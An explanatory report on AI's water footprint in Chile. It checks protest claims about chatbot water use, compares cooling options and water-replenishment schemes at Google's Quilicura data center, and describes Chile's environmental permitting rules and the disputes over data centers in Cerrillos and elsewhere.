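The claim in SiliconANGLE and El Cronista that human answers use no water is inexact, because the volunteers' laptops and the website's server ran on electricity. If 25 laptops each drew 30 watts for 12 hours, they would have used 9 kWh, and power plants would have consumed 28 liters of water to supply it at the American average rate. Gemini would have used about 25 liters, for both cooling and electricity, to answer 25,000 median requests.

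So the project may have saved no water, or used slightly more than it saved. The number of laptops and their power draw are guesses, and the laptops would have used less water if they ran on solar or wind power. Neither total includes visitors' own screens, which stayed on during chats that averaged more than 10 minutes. If each AI request used half a liter, the laptops' water use would have been trivial by comparison.

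### 200 million liters of self-portraits

NGEN attributed 200 million liters of water to a week of AI self-portraits, which would mean 400 million pictures at half a liter each. That number is plausible for a worldwide trend, so the organizers, or whoever first made the estimate, may have multiplied a count of pictures by the same half liter. No published calculation confirms this. Soon after the protest, Newsweek repeated the bottle figure in an article about a trend for AI caricatures, one of the cases on Masley's list.

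At 10 milliliters per picture, 400 million pictures would use 4 million liters of water, which is 2% of the claimed amount and about what Google's data center in Quilicura consumes in three days. To use the claimed amount, people would have had to make 20 billion self-portraits in a week, more than two for every person on Earth and more than all the requests ChatGPT received in a typical week of mid-2025. Pictures may take more energy than this assumes, but they would have to take 50 times as much for the claim to be right.

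### More than all bottled water?

SiliconANGLE wrote that AI is believed to consume more water than the 450 billion liters of bottled water that people drink each year. This claim has a better basis. The Dutch researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated that AI's water footprint in 2025 could be 312.5 to 764.6 billion liters. Scimex's *AI may be using the power of New York* describes this as "in the range of" the world's bottled water, and VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025) says AI could consume "as much" as that. "More than" goes further than the study, since the estimate ranges from about 30% below bottled water consumption to 70% above it.

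The range is wide because companies do not report AI's water use separately. De Vries-Gao's *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* explains in its abstract that AI's share can only be approximated from the general performance of data centers, and that many companies do not disclose enough even for that. Fewer than a third of data center operators measure water usage effectiveness (WUE), according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*.

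A rough calculation gives a result near the bottom of his range. AI used an estimated 15–20% of data centers' electricity in 2024, according to VU Amsterdam. The same share of the 448 terawatt-hours for 2025 would be 67 to 90 terawatt-hours. Assuming Google's cooling and American power plants, each kilowatt-hour takes about 4.2 liters of water, for a total of 280 to 380 billion liters. That is less than the figure for bottled water, but AI's share of the electricity very probably grew in 2025, so its water use could easily have exceeded that figure.

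Bottled water is also a small amount to compare AI's water use with. Boisier and colleagues' estimates imply that Chile consumes around 16 trillion liters of water a year, mostly on farms, and all the world's bottled water equals about 3% of that. The comparison makes AI's water use sound enormous because people think of bottled water as a lot of water, even though most of the water they depend on goes into growing food.

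El Cronista cited a different global projection, that AI will use billions of cubic meters of water a year. This is probably the GPT-3 study's projection that AI will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters in 2027. Power plants take in nearly all of that water for cooling and return most of it. Li and colleagues projected that AI would consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters (380 to 600 billion liters), about a tenth as much as it withdraws and close to de Vries-Gao's range for 2025.

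## What would reduce the water taken

Changing how Google cools its Quilicura data center would reduce local water use the most, because that center takes most of the water that data centers use there. Paying farmers to use less water would probably come second, provided they draw on the same aquifer. Sending fewer casual messages to chatbots, as the campaign asked, would help least, because few of those messages are likely to reach Quilicura and each uses very little water.

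### Where a request goes

A chatbot request uses Quilicura's water only if the company sends it to a data center there that cools its equipment by evaporating water. Ascenty's buildings evaporate almost none, and Microsoft says it uses none for cooling, which leaves Google's data center and perhaps Sonda's.

AI companies generally send a request to a data center that has the right model loaded and enough free chips, preferably one near the user. They don't tell the user which data center it was. Businesses that rent AI through a cloud service can often choose the region, but people using a chatbot app cannot. Google publishes the yearly water use of its data center locations, but its page about the Chilean center, *Quilicura, Chile*, does not list the services that run there, so it is unknown whether Gemini or any other large AI model does.

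The campaign's website used the example of someone making funny images in New York or Berlin. Pitavy similarly writes that data centers link the wetland's water to his own Google search in France. It is physically possible for a data center in Chile to serve users that far away. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the roughly 12,500 kilometers between Berlin and Santiago add at least an eighth of a second to a round trip. The distance from New York adds about a twelfth of a second. Users already waiting several seconds for an answer would not notice either delay.

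It is also unlikely. Google's Quilicura data center consumed 121.8 million gallons of water in 2024, and Google as a whole consumed about 9.9 billion gallons of fresh water in 2025. If Google distributed requests around the world at random, in proportion to the water each data center consumes, about 1 in 80 would go to Quilicura. Companies prefer nearby data centers, so the share for a user in Berlin is probably much smaller. For a user in Santiago it could be far larger, so Chileans would have been a better example.

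### Would fewer requests save water?

Even if a request would have been processed in Quilicura, not sending it saves less water than the average request uses. Idle servers still draw some power, and the operator may use the free time for other work, such as processing videos or training a model.

Suppose neither of these happened and every skipped text request saved 0.26 milliliters of water, Google's figure for cooling. To cut the Quilicura center's water consumption by 1%, people would have to skip almost 50 million requests a day that it would otherwise have processed. Google says a median text request uses less energy than watching television for nine seconds.

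The case for restraint is stronger when it is based on total demand. Google's energy per text request fell by a factor of 33 in a year, but its total electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, according to Brandt's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) adds that the company's water use also reached a record, because its AI infrastructure is growing faster than its efficiency is improving. Google's data centers consumed 4.3 billion gallons of water in 2021, according to Trellis' *Sip or guzzle?*, less than half of the 2025 figure. The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* judges that Google is doing close to everything one company can do on the supply side, which would leave demand as the thing to change.

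Companies build data centers for the demand they expect, so if millions of people used AI less, some of those planned around Santiago might never be built. But new data centers in Quilicura mostly use closed-loop cooling, so building fewer of them would save electricity and land but little local water. Google's existing center is the exception, because more computing there evaporates more water. Its water consumption rose 16% in 2024. Cutting back on casual text chats would save much less than cutting back on AI video and long automated tasks, which need far more computing.

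Awareness can also lead to rules. Quartz reports that water utilities in Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale, in the Arizona desert, have passed ordinances that cap industrial water use and make developers find additional supplies. It also cites a Gallup survey where more than 70% of Americans opposed data center construction nearby. Half of the respondents gave the effect on resources as a reason, and one in five mentioned water. In Horndal, Sweden, residents worried about a nearby lake, and Google designed its data center there to use air cooling, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*.

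These changes came from people or utilities with a say over a particular site, and none required anyone to use a chatbot less. Quili.AI could have a similar effect if it led people to demand standards for data centers, but the organizers no longer mention that demand in their published results.

Mueller, the Constellation Research analyst, was only partly right to compare Quili.AI to buying carbon credits for a flight. A passenger who buys credits still flies and pays someone else to cut emissions, while a visitor to Quili.AI may have skipped a request to an AI model, which is closer to taking the train for one trip. The comparison does capture the risk that a small gesture makes people feel they have dealt with the problem. It also fits corporate water replenishment much better than the protest, because a company that pays for replenishment keeps evaporating water while someone else saves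 it.

### Cooling without evaporation

If Google replaced the cooling towers at its Quilicura data center with a system that doesn't evaporate water, it would eliminate nearly all of the center's water consumption, which was 461 million liters in 2024, and most of its withdrawals, which were 829 million liters. Google could make this change without anyone having to know where requests run or whether they involve AI.

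Cooling with air instead of water uses more electricity. If water cooling saves about 10% of a data center's energy, as Google says, switching to air would raise energy use by about 11%. In Quilicura, PUE, the measure of electrical overhead, would rise from 1.09 to about 1.21. That is still much better than the average of 1.54 that operators reported in a 2025 survey cited by Brandt.

The power plants that supply the extra electricity may themselves use water. Google does not publish the Quilicura center's electricity use, but its reported evaporation and the company's total for Latin America suggest an average of 36 to 57 megawatts (MW). An 11% increase would add 4 to 6 MW, or 35 to 56 million kilowatt-hours a year. The effect on water depends on how much the power plants consume per kilowatt-hour. Published estimates for that, none of them specific to Chile, give very different results:

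| Water consumed by power plants, liters per kWh | Extra water at power plants, million liters a year | Net change from ending evaporation, million liters a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.29 (low estimate) | 45 to 72 | 389 to 416 saved |
| 3.14 (American average) | 110 to 175 | 286 to 351 saved |
| 10 (implied by UN University) | 350 to 556 | from 111 saved to 95 lost |

Chile is probably closest to the top row. Solar panels and wind turbines need almost no water to generate electricity, and Chile's coal plants are on the coast and mostly cool with seawater. The highest estimates usually include evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Quilicura would gain even in the bottom row, because its aquifer does not supply the hydroelectric dams.

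Chillers use more electricity when the air outside is hot, so on a January afternoon the extra electricity for air cooling could be well above 11%. Cooling towers also use the most water on those afternoons. But Chile has plenty of solar power in the middle of a summer day, and Santiago's nights are cool enough to make air cooling much easier. Powering air cooling is hardest in the early evening, when the air is still warm, the sun has gone, and the grid relies more on hydropower, gas and coal.

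Latin American Post warns that a company can buy renewable energy on paper without having clean power at every hour. Google, for example, buys 80 MW from the El Romero solar farm in Chile, and its *Driving sustainable innovation for society* says Chilean solar power supplies the Quilicura center. But the center runs all night, when the farm produces nothing.

Google defends water cooling on climate grounds. It estimated that the method reduced its data centers' carbon footprint by about 300,000 tons of carbon dioxide in 2021, Trellis reports. The company says it will keep using water in some regions while power grids become cleaner, and it accepts that this will increase its water footprint. Ben Townsend, who leads Google's infrastructure and water strategy, told Trellis that the balance between water and carbon differs greatly from place to place. In Chile, the climate argument for water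 cooling gets weaker as the country adds solar and wind power.

Quilicura looks like a place for air cooling under Google's current standards. In June 2026, the company promised to consider water cooling for new data centers only where local water resources are "healthy and resilient", and otherwise to use air or recycled water. Parra reports that Google has already chosen air cooling for its planned center in Cerrillos. Cerrillos is in the same stressed basin as Quilicura. The Quilicura center opened in 2015, so this promise doesn't cover it. But Google writes on its sustainability page that it applies this test "at each data center campus". If that includes old sites, the company should explain how Quilicura passes.

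Converting a working data center is harder than designing a new one. Google would need room for chillers or large fans, more electrical equipment, and a way to change the cooling without shutting down the servers. With a partial conversion, the center could evaporate water only on the 25 hottest days of the year, the number Microsoft once expected for its own Quilicura design. It would then probably consume less than a tenth of the water it does now, but it would take that water on the worst days to do so.

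Air cooling can create other problems for neighbors. In Cerrillos, local groups now object to noise and "heat islands" from Google's redesigned data center, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026).

Recycled water would avoid the extra electricity. At Google's center in Douglas County, Georgia, only 13.2 million of the 422 million gallons withdrawn in 2021 were drinking water, according to Trellis. The rest came from a sewage treatment plant, through a facility that Google paid for about five miles away. In Quilicura, recycled water would spare the aquifer, but the basin would still lose water because the towers would evaporate water that would otherwise have returned to a river, where farms downstream might have used it.

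The aquifer benefits only if nobody else pumps the water Google leaves in the ground. Owners can sell or lease water rights in Chile. If Google stopped pumping and sold its right to 50 liters per second to a factory next door, Quilicura might gain nothing, or even lose water if the factory used the full amount. A conversion would help most if Google also gave up the right or committed to leaving it unused.

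### How a company earns credit for water

Google says replenishment aims to "return" water (the quotation marks are Google's) or improve water quality and ecosystem health through projects in the watersheds where it operates. The company does not have to put water back where it took it, and a project can count toward replenishment by getting someone else to use less water.

Kilimo, a company that helps farmers irrigate more precisely, works with Google in the Maipo basin. Its software combines satellite images, weather and soil data to recommend how much water each plot needs every week. It then calculates the saving:

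liters saved = irrigation expected without the project − irrigation measured

The expected amount is based on the farm's past irrigation, adjusted for rainfall, according to FreshPlaza's *Chile uses data driven irrigation to manage water use*. Farmers get paid once Kilimo verifies the saving. One farm in the basin received US$5,000 in a year. Kilimo's chief executive, Jairo Trad, says water for farming is "essentially free", so farmers otherwise have little reason to save it.

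The calculation can credit a project with water that the basin never gained. If a farmer cuts irrigation from 1,000 liters to 900, the project earns 100 liters of credit. The basin gains that water if it would have evaporated from bare soil, but not if it would have seeped past the roots into the groundwater, because then it would have returned to the basin anyway. Boisier and colleagues estimate that about 23% of irrigation water in Chile seeps back, which is enough to matter. The credit can also be too high if the farmer uses the saved water to plant more trees, or would have cut back anyway because of the drought.

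If the savings are real, they are large and cheap. Microsoft reports Kilimo's claim that 11 farms in the Maipo basin saved 60 million cubic feet of water in three years. That is about 570 million liters a year, more than Google's Quilicura center consumed in 2024. Each farm would have saved an average of about 51 million liters a year, which is plausible for a saving of one-fifth on some 25 hectares of orchard. That is enough to cool the servers for about 200 billion text requests, at 0.26 milliliters each.

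If the farm that received US$5,000 saved the average amount of water, it earned about 10 cents per 1,000 liters. At that rate, paying farmers to save as much water as the Quilicura center consumes would cost about US$45,000 a year, before Kilimo's fees. New cooling equipment for a large data center would cost many millions of dollars, which helps explain why companies prefer replenishment.

### Google's totals

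Google reports that its water projects replenished about 7.7 billion gallons (29 billion liters) of water in 2025, or 78% of the fresh water it consumed. At the end of that year it had 165 projects in 97 watersheds. The company wants to reach 120% by 2030, but that goal is an average across all its offices and data centers, so Google could meet it with a surplus in Arizona and a shortfall in Chile.

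In June 2026, Google announced five commitments, the first of which is to replenish more water than it consumes. It also promised to help utilities modernize their infrastructure, use air cooling or recycled water where local sources are at high risk, keep publishing its annual water use, and look for alternatives to fresh water. Townsend told The Verge, as quoted by Quartz, that communities could use the list as a "blueprint" when any company wants to build nearby.

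Google first announced US$17 million in new funding for projects in seven American states. By 19 November 2026, it had raised this to more than US$100 million in 14 states. The list of new projects includes none in Chile.

Google expects its current projects to replenish more than 19 billion gallons a year by 2030, more than twice what it consumed in 2024. But if its consumption keeps rising at the average rate since 2021, about 23% a year, Google will consume roughly 28 billion gallons in 2030. The projects would then replace about two-thirds of that, a smaller share than in 2025. More than 700 further proposals are under review, so replenishment may still catch up with consumption.

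### Would the water reach Quilicura?

Google's *2026 Water Stewardship Project Portfolio* (2026) lists eight projects in Chile, all in or around the Maipo basin, but gives no number of liters for any of them. Google's *Our water stewardship projects* includes map coordinates for four, enough to estimate their distance from Quilicura. Each has only one point on the map, although the farms or wetlands may be spread out.

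| Project | Distance or place | Likely effect on Quilicura's aquifer |
|---|---|---|
| Two wetland projects in the high Andes | About 75 and 100 km to the southeast | Little, except through river or tap water |
| Kilimo irrigation, first phase | About 16 km to the north | Possible, if the farms use connected groundwater |
| Kilimo irrigation, expansion | About 65 km to the southwest | Very probably none |
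| Reservoir repair and canal lining | Curacaví, west of Santiago | Very probably none |
| Irrigation software on 150 hectares | Santiago region, exact place not given | Unknown |
| Study of groundwater recharge | Central Santiago Aquifer | None yet |

Saving water can help users downstream, but not upstream. Curacaví lies in a separate valley, and its stream joins the Maipo River far downstream of Santiago, so water saved there may help nearby farmers but cannot refill wells in Quilicura.

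The Curacaví projects help farmers use more water and may not leave any more in nature. Google is paying to line more than four kilometers of an irrigation canal with concrete so that less water seeps away and farmers have more to use, but some of that seepage probably fed the groundwater. The repaired reservoir is also meant to give farmers more water. Both projects could still be valuable in a drought.

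In the Andes, Google supports work by The Nature Conservancy, an American conservation organization, to restore more than 70 hectares of damaged wetlands. Workers loosen compacted soil and keep out traffic and grazing animals. Healthy wetlands can hold water back and release it slowly, which helps everyone who depends on the river. The work may benefit Quilicura's households through their tap water, but it does little for Quilicura's own wetland, which depends on shallow groundwater and runoff from nearby hills.

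The irrigation project to the north is the most promising, because streams there drain south toward Quilicura. If the farms pump from groundwater that connects to Quilicura's aquifer, pumping less could slow the fall in local water levels. Google says it is investing in precision irrigation on 260 hectares of the basin. Across these and the other 150 hectares, Google would need to save about 1,100 cubic meters per hectare each year to match the Quilicura center's consumption. That is 11 to 14% of what an irrigated orchard in this climate loses to the air, which seems achievable. So Google may well be able to balance its consumption across the basin, even if most of the saved water never comes near Quilicura.

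Replenishing the aquifer directly would be better still. Operators can do this by channeling surplus river water into ponds, where it sinks into the ground. Google paid for a study of the technical, economic and legal conditions for such a project in the Central Santiago Aquifer. The study is complete, but the portfolio lists no follow-up construction.

### The forest and the garden

Google's best-known compensation project in Quilicura is the Quilicura Urban Forest, a park it opened in 2019. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech giants build dozens of data centers in Chile*, the forest was meant to offset air pollution, not the data center's water use. It did not replace any water, and young trees in a dry climate need irrigation.

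On its website, Google calls the park a "beautiful urban oasis" that employees helped bring back to life, but Latin American Post describes weeds on the paths and limp irrigation lines. According to Myle, local councillor Alexandra Arancibia also reports withered plants and broken irrigation, and considers the project a failure. These accounts could all be accurate for different years, since Google's description is undated and a young park can deteriorate quickly without water.

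Pitavy found that Google's community garden also died for lack of care. Vallejos Calderón told the news agency EFE that the forest was never effective compensation, because "what needed compensating was water to restore the wetland".

Both projects needed someone to look after them for years after they opened. Peña, the researcher who follows the industry, told EFE that local governments aren't prepared to monitor companies' long-term performance. Kilimo's expanded irrigation project is due to run for seven years and measures water use throughout, which gives it a better chance than a park that Google opened and left to decline. Quilicura still lacks measurements of the water level in wells near the wetland.

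## How Chile permits data centers and what residents have contested

A developer in Chile can often build a data center without an environmental assessment if the site stores less than 1,000 tonnes of diesel and needs only a short power line. The amount of water the center takes has little effect on whether it needs an assessment. Until January 2026 the diesel limit was 80 tonnes, low enough that almost any large data center needed one. The best-known dispute under the old rules was in Cerrillos, in southwest Santiago, where Google gave up a plan to pump up to 169 liters of groundwater per second after residents and the municipality went to court.

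### Inquiry, declaration and study

Chile's general environmental law, Law 19.300, lists the types of project that need an environmental assessment before construction. A regulation sets the thresholds, such as tonnes of fuel or kilometers of power line, and the government can change that regulation by decree, without a vote in Congress. The Environmental Assessment Service (SEA) runs the assessment system, known as the SEIA.

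Developers who think their project falls outside the list can send the SEA a relevance inquiry, and the SEA tells them whether they must enter the system. In El Ciudadano's *OLCA und Mosacat fordern Umweltbewertung für Googles geplantes Rechenzentrum in Cerrillos* (2026), the Latin American Observatory of Environmental Conflicts (OLCA), a Chilean organization, objects that in these inquiries the SEA relies mainly on what the company reports, does not study the impacts fully and does not consult the public. Google's Quilicura data center went ahead on the basis of a relevance inquiry in 2013, and it is unclear whether the SEA examined how much water the cooling towers would evaporate.

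A project on the list enters the SEIA with either a declaration or a full impact study. In a declaration, which is shorter, the developer argues that the project will have no significant effect on health, natural resources, heritage or anything else the law protects. A developer who can't rule out such effects has to write the full study and propose ways to reduce, repair or compensate for the harm. The SEA sends either document to other state bodies, passes their questions to the developer and collects the answers. A regional commission, made up mostly of the ministries' regional heads, then approves or rejects the project.

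Residents can comment on every full study, but they have to request a comment period for a declaration. The SEA lists new declarations in the official gazette each month. According to a notice in the Diario Oficial (2025), two citizens' organizations or ten directly affected people then have 30 working days to make the request, if the project meets certain conditions. Few people read the gazette, so a neighborhood can easily miss the deadline.

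### Why diesel mattered more than water

Data centers are not on the list of project types that must enter Chile's environmental impact assessment system (SEIA), but some of their components can require them to enter it. Carey's *Dirección Ejecutiva del SEA publica criterio de evaluación*, a law firm's summary of an SEA guide from January 2026, lists power lines, generators and stored fuel among the conditions for entry. Google's Cerrillos project needed an assessment because of its power line, not because of the three wells it planned to use, according to the environmental court's ruling (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, *Sentencia R 271 2020*, 2024).

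Once its diesel tanks bring a project into the system, though, reviewers also examine its effects on groundwater.

Data centers store diesel for backup generators. According to the Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental, Ascenty's planned "Data Hall Quilicura" has 30 generators, each with a 30-cubic-meter tank that holds enough to run it at full load for 38 hours. Together the tanks hold 765 tonnes. Four of them would have exceeded the old limit, but today the project would not need an assessment because of its fuel alone.

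The government raised the limits in Supreme Decree 17 of 2025, the Ministerio del Medio Ambiente's *Aprueba modificación al Decreto Supremo Nº 40* (2026). President Gabriel Boric signed it on 17 June 2025, and the official gazette published it on 21 January 2026, ten days before Quili.AI.

| What brings a project into the SEIA | Old rule | Since January 2026 | Google's new plan for Cerrillos |
|---|---|---|---|
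| Storing flammable substances | 80 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 695.9 tonnes |
| A power line above 23 kilovolts | Any length | Longer than 2 km | 0.4 km |

Google's new plan for Cerrillos includes 120.25 megawatts (MW) of generators. With the same amount of fuel per megawatt, a data center would have reached the old limit at about 14 MW of backup power. It would reach the new limit at about 173 MW, more than the 166 MW InvestChile reports for all data centers operating in the country.

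The generators could also have triggered an assessment, because power plants above 3 MW need one. Carey's summary of the guide lists emergency and backup generators above 3 MW among the conditions that require an assessment. Yet in October 2026 the SEA decided that Google's generators did not count because they would only provide backup, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026). Either the guide has an exception that Carey's summary leaves out, or the SEA changed its interpretation. If backup generators counted, nearly every large data center would still need an assessment.

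A data center's water use can still lead indirectly to an environmental assessment, through wastewater treatment. The decree requires an assessment for any plant that treats 160 cubic meters or more of industrial wastewater a day. Google's Quilicura center discharges about 1,000 cubic meters a day. A new center like it would probably need an assessment if it treated that water on site, but perhaps not if it sent the water straight to a sewer.

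### Was the decree written for data centers?

In August 2026, several organizations complained in a letter to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that Boric's government had tailored the rules to data centers. Roa Núñez (2026), in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*, reports on the letter but wrongly adds that the decree "only" changed the fuel and power line rules. The decree has more than 20 changes to the list of project types, including landfills, shellfish farms, mine tailings and sewage plants.

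When the government raised the fuel limit, it also raised the storage limits for toxic, explosive and corrosive substances by between 12 and 83 times. In a table of the proposed changes, the Ministerio del Medio Ambiente (2025) says the new fuel limit is meant to match a 2015 health ministry rule on storing hazardous substances.

Another, stronger argument in the letter is that the government raised the limits for storing flammable substances but not for producing them, and data centers only store fuel. But the organizations overstate their case when they call fuel storage the only condition that brought the industry into the SEIA, since Google's first Cerrillos project entered because of its power line.

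Most plausibly, the decree was a general loosening of the rules, and the government knew data centers would benefit. The law firm Guerrero writes in *Modificación al Reglamento del SEIA* (2026) that the 2-kilometer rule favors data centers and was among the most debated points in the public consultation. Boric's government also wanted more data centers, and the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan Nacional de Data Centers* for 2024 to 2030 set out to make Chile an attractive place for the industry to invest.

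### Cerrillos, 2019 to 2024

Google applied to build in Cerrillos through a subsidiary, Inversiones y Servicios Dataluna. The SEA accepted its declaration for review on 19 July 2019. Google planned a US$200 million data center on about 23 hectares, with cooling towers and three wells in the Santiago Central Aquifer.

On 19 August 2019 the SEA received a request for a public comment period and refused it as too late. The request came a month after the SEA accepted the declaration, which would be within the current limit of 30 working days. The regional commission approved the project on 24 February 2020.

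Opponents included the municipality and a residents' group, the Community Socio-environmental Movement for Water and Territory (MOSACAT). After the SEA rejected a request to annul the approval, the municipality and a group of residents took the matter to the Second Environmental Court. The court refused to hear the residents' case because their lawyer's authorization was not in order, but the Supreme Court intervened and reinstated it.

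The judges had scheduled a hearing for 2 December 2021, but the parties asked for a 90-day pause. On 16 February 2022 Google filed a relevance inquiry, asking the SEA whether it needed an environmental assessment to replace the cooling towers with air-cooled chillers, which would end the use of groundwater. The timing suggests that the two sides were negotiating, although no agreement is public. In June the SEA replied that no assessment was needed.

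The municipality then withdrew its case because Google would no longer use groundwater for cooling. Thirteen residents also withdrew, leaving only Claudia Fuentes Lizama. Her lawyer tried to resign but never completed the formalities, so he or she formally remained her lawyer. Google joined the case on the SEA's side and argued that Fuentes had no right to sue, partly because she now lived in another municipality. It also argued that the assessment had properly ruled out significant effects and that water use was no longer at issue.

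On 26 February 2024 the court decided partly in her favor. According to El Ciudadano, it found that the SEA lacked the data to rule out significant effects on the aquifer, which the judges considered highly vulnerable. The SEA had to reopen the assessment and consider climate change and the new cooling system. Google could not build without a new approval. Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) describes an outcry among residents and local officials over the project's possible effects. Google told La Tercera (2024) that it would keep working with the authorities and that sustainability was "at the center of everything we do".

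The ruling mattered even though Google had already proposed air cooling, because the 2020 approval was for a center with cooling towers, and a company is not obliged to build the version it asks about in an inquiry. Google could presumably have returned to using well water. In September 2024 it announced that it would not go ahead with the original design, and it later gave up the permit.

### How much is 169 liters per second?

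This data center could have used as much water as all the homes in Cerrillos combined, a municipality of 80,000 people. Opponents often say it would have used as much in a day as those residents use at home in a year, but its daily use comes to about 180 liters per resident, which is what a person normally uses at home in a day.

Karen Hao made a larger error about the same plan in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), writing that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the people of Cerrillos. If the data center used 169 liters per second, that would leave each resident using less than a fifth of a liter a day for drinking, cooking and washing. The blogger Masley pointed out the mistake, and Hao published a correction, explaining that liters and cubic meters had been confused in the figures for the population's use.

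Real use would probably have stayed well below 169 liters per second, because evaporating that much water removes about 414 MW of heat, and Google's new plan for the same site has 120 MW of generators. Removing 120 MW by evaporation takes about 49 liters per second. If the Cerrillos towers had drained the same share of their water as the Quilicura towers do, the wells would have had to supply about 88 liters per second, more than three times what Google withdraws in Quilicura. This estimate is rough because the original project may have been a different size.

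### The same site, without an assessment

In June 2026 Google returned with a relevance inquiry for a data center in Cerrillos. The data center would cost US$200 million, cover 23 hectares and be built in four phases. Its 63 air coolers would use no water.

In documents sent to the SEA, OLCA and MOSACAT argued that this was still the 2019 project, with the same owner, land and budget, and that Google could not avoid the court's ruling by filing it as new. The letter to the Inter-American Commission points out that the same court had considered an inquiry insufficient for the original project.

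On 16 October the SEA decided that the project did not need an assessment. It stays under the fuel limit, its power line is short, and the SEA did not count the generators.

The organizations have a stronger case than Google on procedure, because the judges wanted the new cooling system to go through a fresh assessment and it never did. Google's case is stronger on water, since the court annulled part of the approval because of the aquifer, and a center that pumps no cooling water can't drain it. It is unclear whether Google still holds its rights to the three wells or whether somebody else could now use them.

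### Noise, heat and diesel

El Ciudadano reports that in November 2026 MOSACAT and OLCA took their objections to the environment committee of Santiago's regional council. Jorge López of MOSACAT spoke about noise, heat, electricity and water, and asked the regional government to pay for an independent study. The water objection no longer applies because the design now uses air cooling, though air cooling does need more electricity. The objections about noise and heat are new, and nobody outside the company has had to answer them.

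Noise depends on the fans, the distance to the nearest homes and any barriers in between. An assessment would normally include a noise calculation.

The worry about heat has some basis. If the computers used the full 120 MW, the site would give off about 520 watts per square meter day and night, roughly half the strength of midday summer sunshine. Wind would spread the heat, and the effect on Santiago as a whole would be small, but people living next to the site might notice it on a still evening. Lucio Cuenca, OLCA's director, wants someone to examine the combined effect of all the region's data centers, which a relevance inquiry about a single building can't do.

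Google would store about 814,000 liters of diesel above the aquifer that the court tried to protect. A serious leak is unlikely in a modern tank with a second wall or basin around it, but groundwater is very hard to clean. The redesign replaced a threat to the amount of water in the aquifer with a small risk to its quality. Storage rules apply to the tanks whether or not the project goes through the SEIA.

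Cuenca told the council that the change in the rules had left data centers outside the SEIA. A center with more than 1,000 tonnes of diesel or a long power line still has to enter it, but developers can design centers to stay under both limits.

### From Washington to Puente Alto

The dispute reached the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in August 2026. At a hearing in Washington, groups from Chile, Mexico and the United States argued that the burdens of AI were moving to Latin America, according to Opazo (2026), in *Inteligencia Artificial*. Cuenca said that Chile had rolled out a regulatory "red carpet" by guiding companies on land, energy and connections and letting projects go ahead without an assessment.

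The letter about the decree followed on 20 August. OLCA, MOSACAT and another Chilean group, Acción Cívica, signed it with an environmental lawyer, a center at Anglia Ruskin University in Britain and a law clinic at the University of Virginia. They asked the commission to use its power to request information from the Chilean government, which would then have to explain its actions. The commission can't cancel a decree or stop construction in Cerrillos.

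Other developers have asked to skip the assessment. DC Terranova filed an inquiry in May for a data center in Alto Jahuel, south of Santiago (Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental, *Se pronuncia sobre consulta de pertinencia de ingreso al SEIA*, 2026). A much larger one is planned for Lampa, which borders Quilicura. *Data centers en Chile* (Montano, 2026) describes a US$850 million project with 100 MW of capacity, 90 chillers and 45 large generators. Its power line would be about 1.7 kilometers long, just short of the limit. The developer says its closed cooling circuit won't evaporate water. The SEA asked for more information on 22 September and suspended its review in the meantime.

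In Puente Alto, in the southeast of the capital, the municipality is fighting a project by the property company STPA. The project would be near the housing estates of Bajos de Mena and an urban wetland on the Maipo River, according to Morel (2026) in *Construcción de data center en Bajos de Mena pone en alerta*. The municipality wrote to the SEA that a "megaproject" of this kind could not be exempt and that the inquiry had gaps and inconsistencies. Mayor Matías Toledo told The Clinic that he did not want a repeat of Cerrillos, where the SEA ruled out a study.

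Toledo calls a full impact study non-negotiable, according to CNN Chile's *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos* (2026). That is more than the old rules usually produced. Google in Cerrillos and Ascenty in Quilicura, for example, both entered the SEIA with the shorter declaration.

Toledo also criticizes President José Antonio Kast's government for setting up a permanent working group to speed up data centers. The group continues a policy Kast inherited, since Boric's government had already raised the diesel limit. Kast's own draft changes to the SEIA, in Ministerio del Medio Ambiente's *Aprueba anteproyecto de modificación del Decreto Supremo Nº 40* (2026), concern housing and mining. The draft would raise the main threshold for mines from 5,000 to 40,000 tonnes of ore a month. It contains nothing on data centers, which have little left to gain from higher thresholds.

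### The case for faster permits

Supporters of faster permits argue that delays hurt the economy. In *Costo Económico por Permisología (ICEP)*, Weber, De la Maza and Villaseca Vial (2026) call excessive state bureaucracy one of the biggest microeconomic barriers to Chile's development, and they have created an index of what slow permits cost. A delay to a US$850 million project postpones construction work, taxes and orders for local suppliers, and an operator that needs computing soon may build in another country.

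The industry has complaints beyond the SEIA. Francisco Basoalto, then president of the Chilean data center association, told Diario Financiero (2025) that zoning rules restricted where companies could build. He also wanted faster investment in power transmission. In its guide to the permits, Boric's government promoted the country's increasingly clean electricity and offered advice on shortening development times.

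There is also an environmental argument for the rule change. A threshold should identify projects likely to do harm, and 80 tonnes of diesel was a poor indicator of harm to water. Under the old rule, an air-cooled data center had to go through the same process as one that evaporated a million liters a day. Most new projects around Santiago already avoid evaporation, so the industry can fairly say that opponents are objecting to an older generation of data centers. The 2-kilometer rule also gives companies a reason to build near a substation, where they need fewer new pylons or trenches.

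Opponents answer that a company's choice of cooling is voluntary. The fuel and power line rules would still let a developer propose another center with cooling towers and avoid an assessment by keeping its diesel under 1,000 tonnes. Air-cooled centers also make noise and heat, and their generators pollute the air in a region where pollution already exceeds legal limits. The letter to the Inter-American Commission adds that the SEA notifies only the company of its answer to an inquiry and that no third party has standing to challenge it. When a project avoids an assessment this way, residents therefore lose the chance both to comment and to sue.

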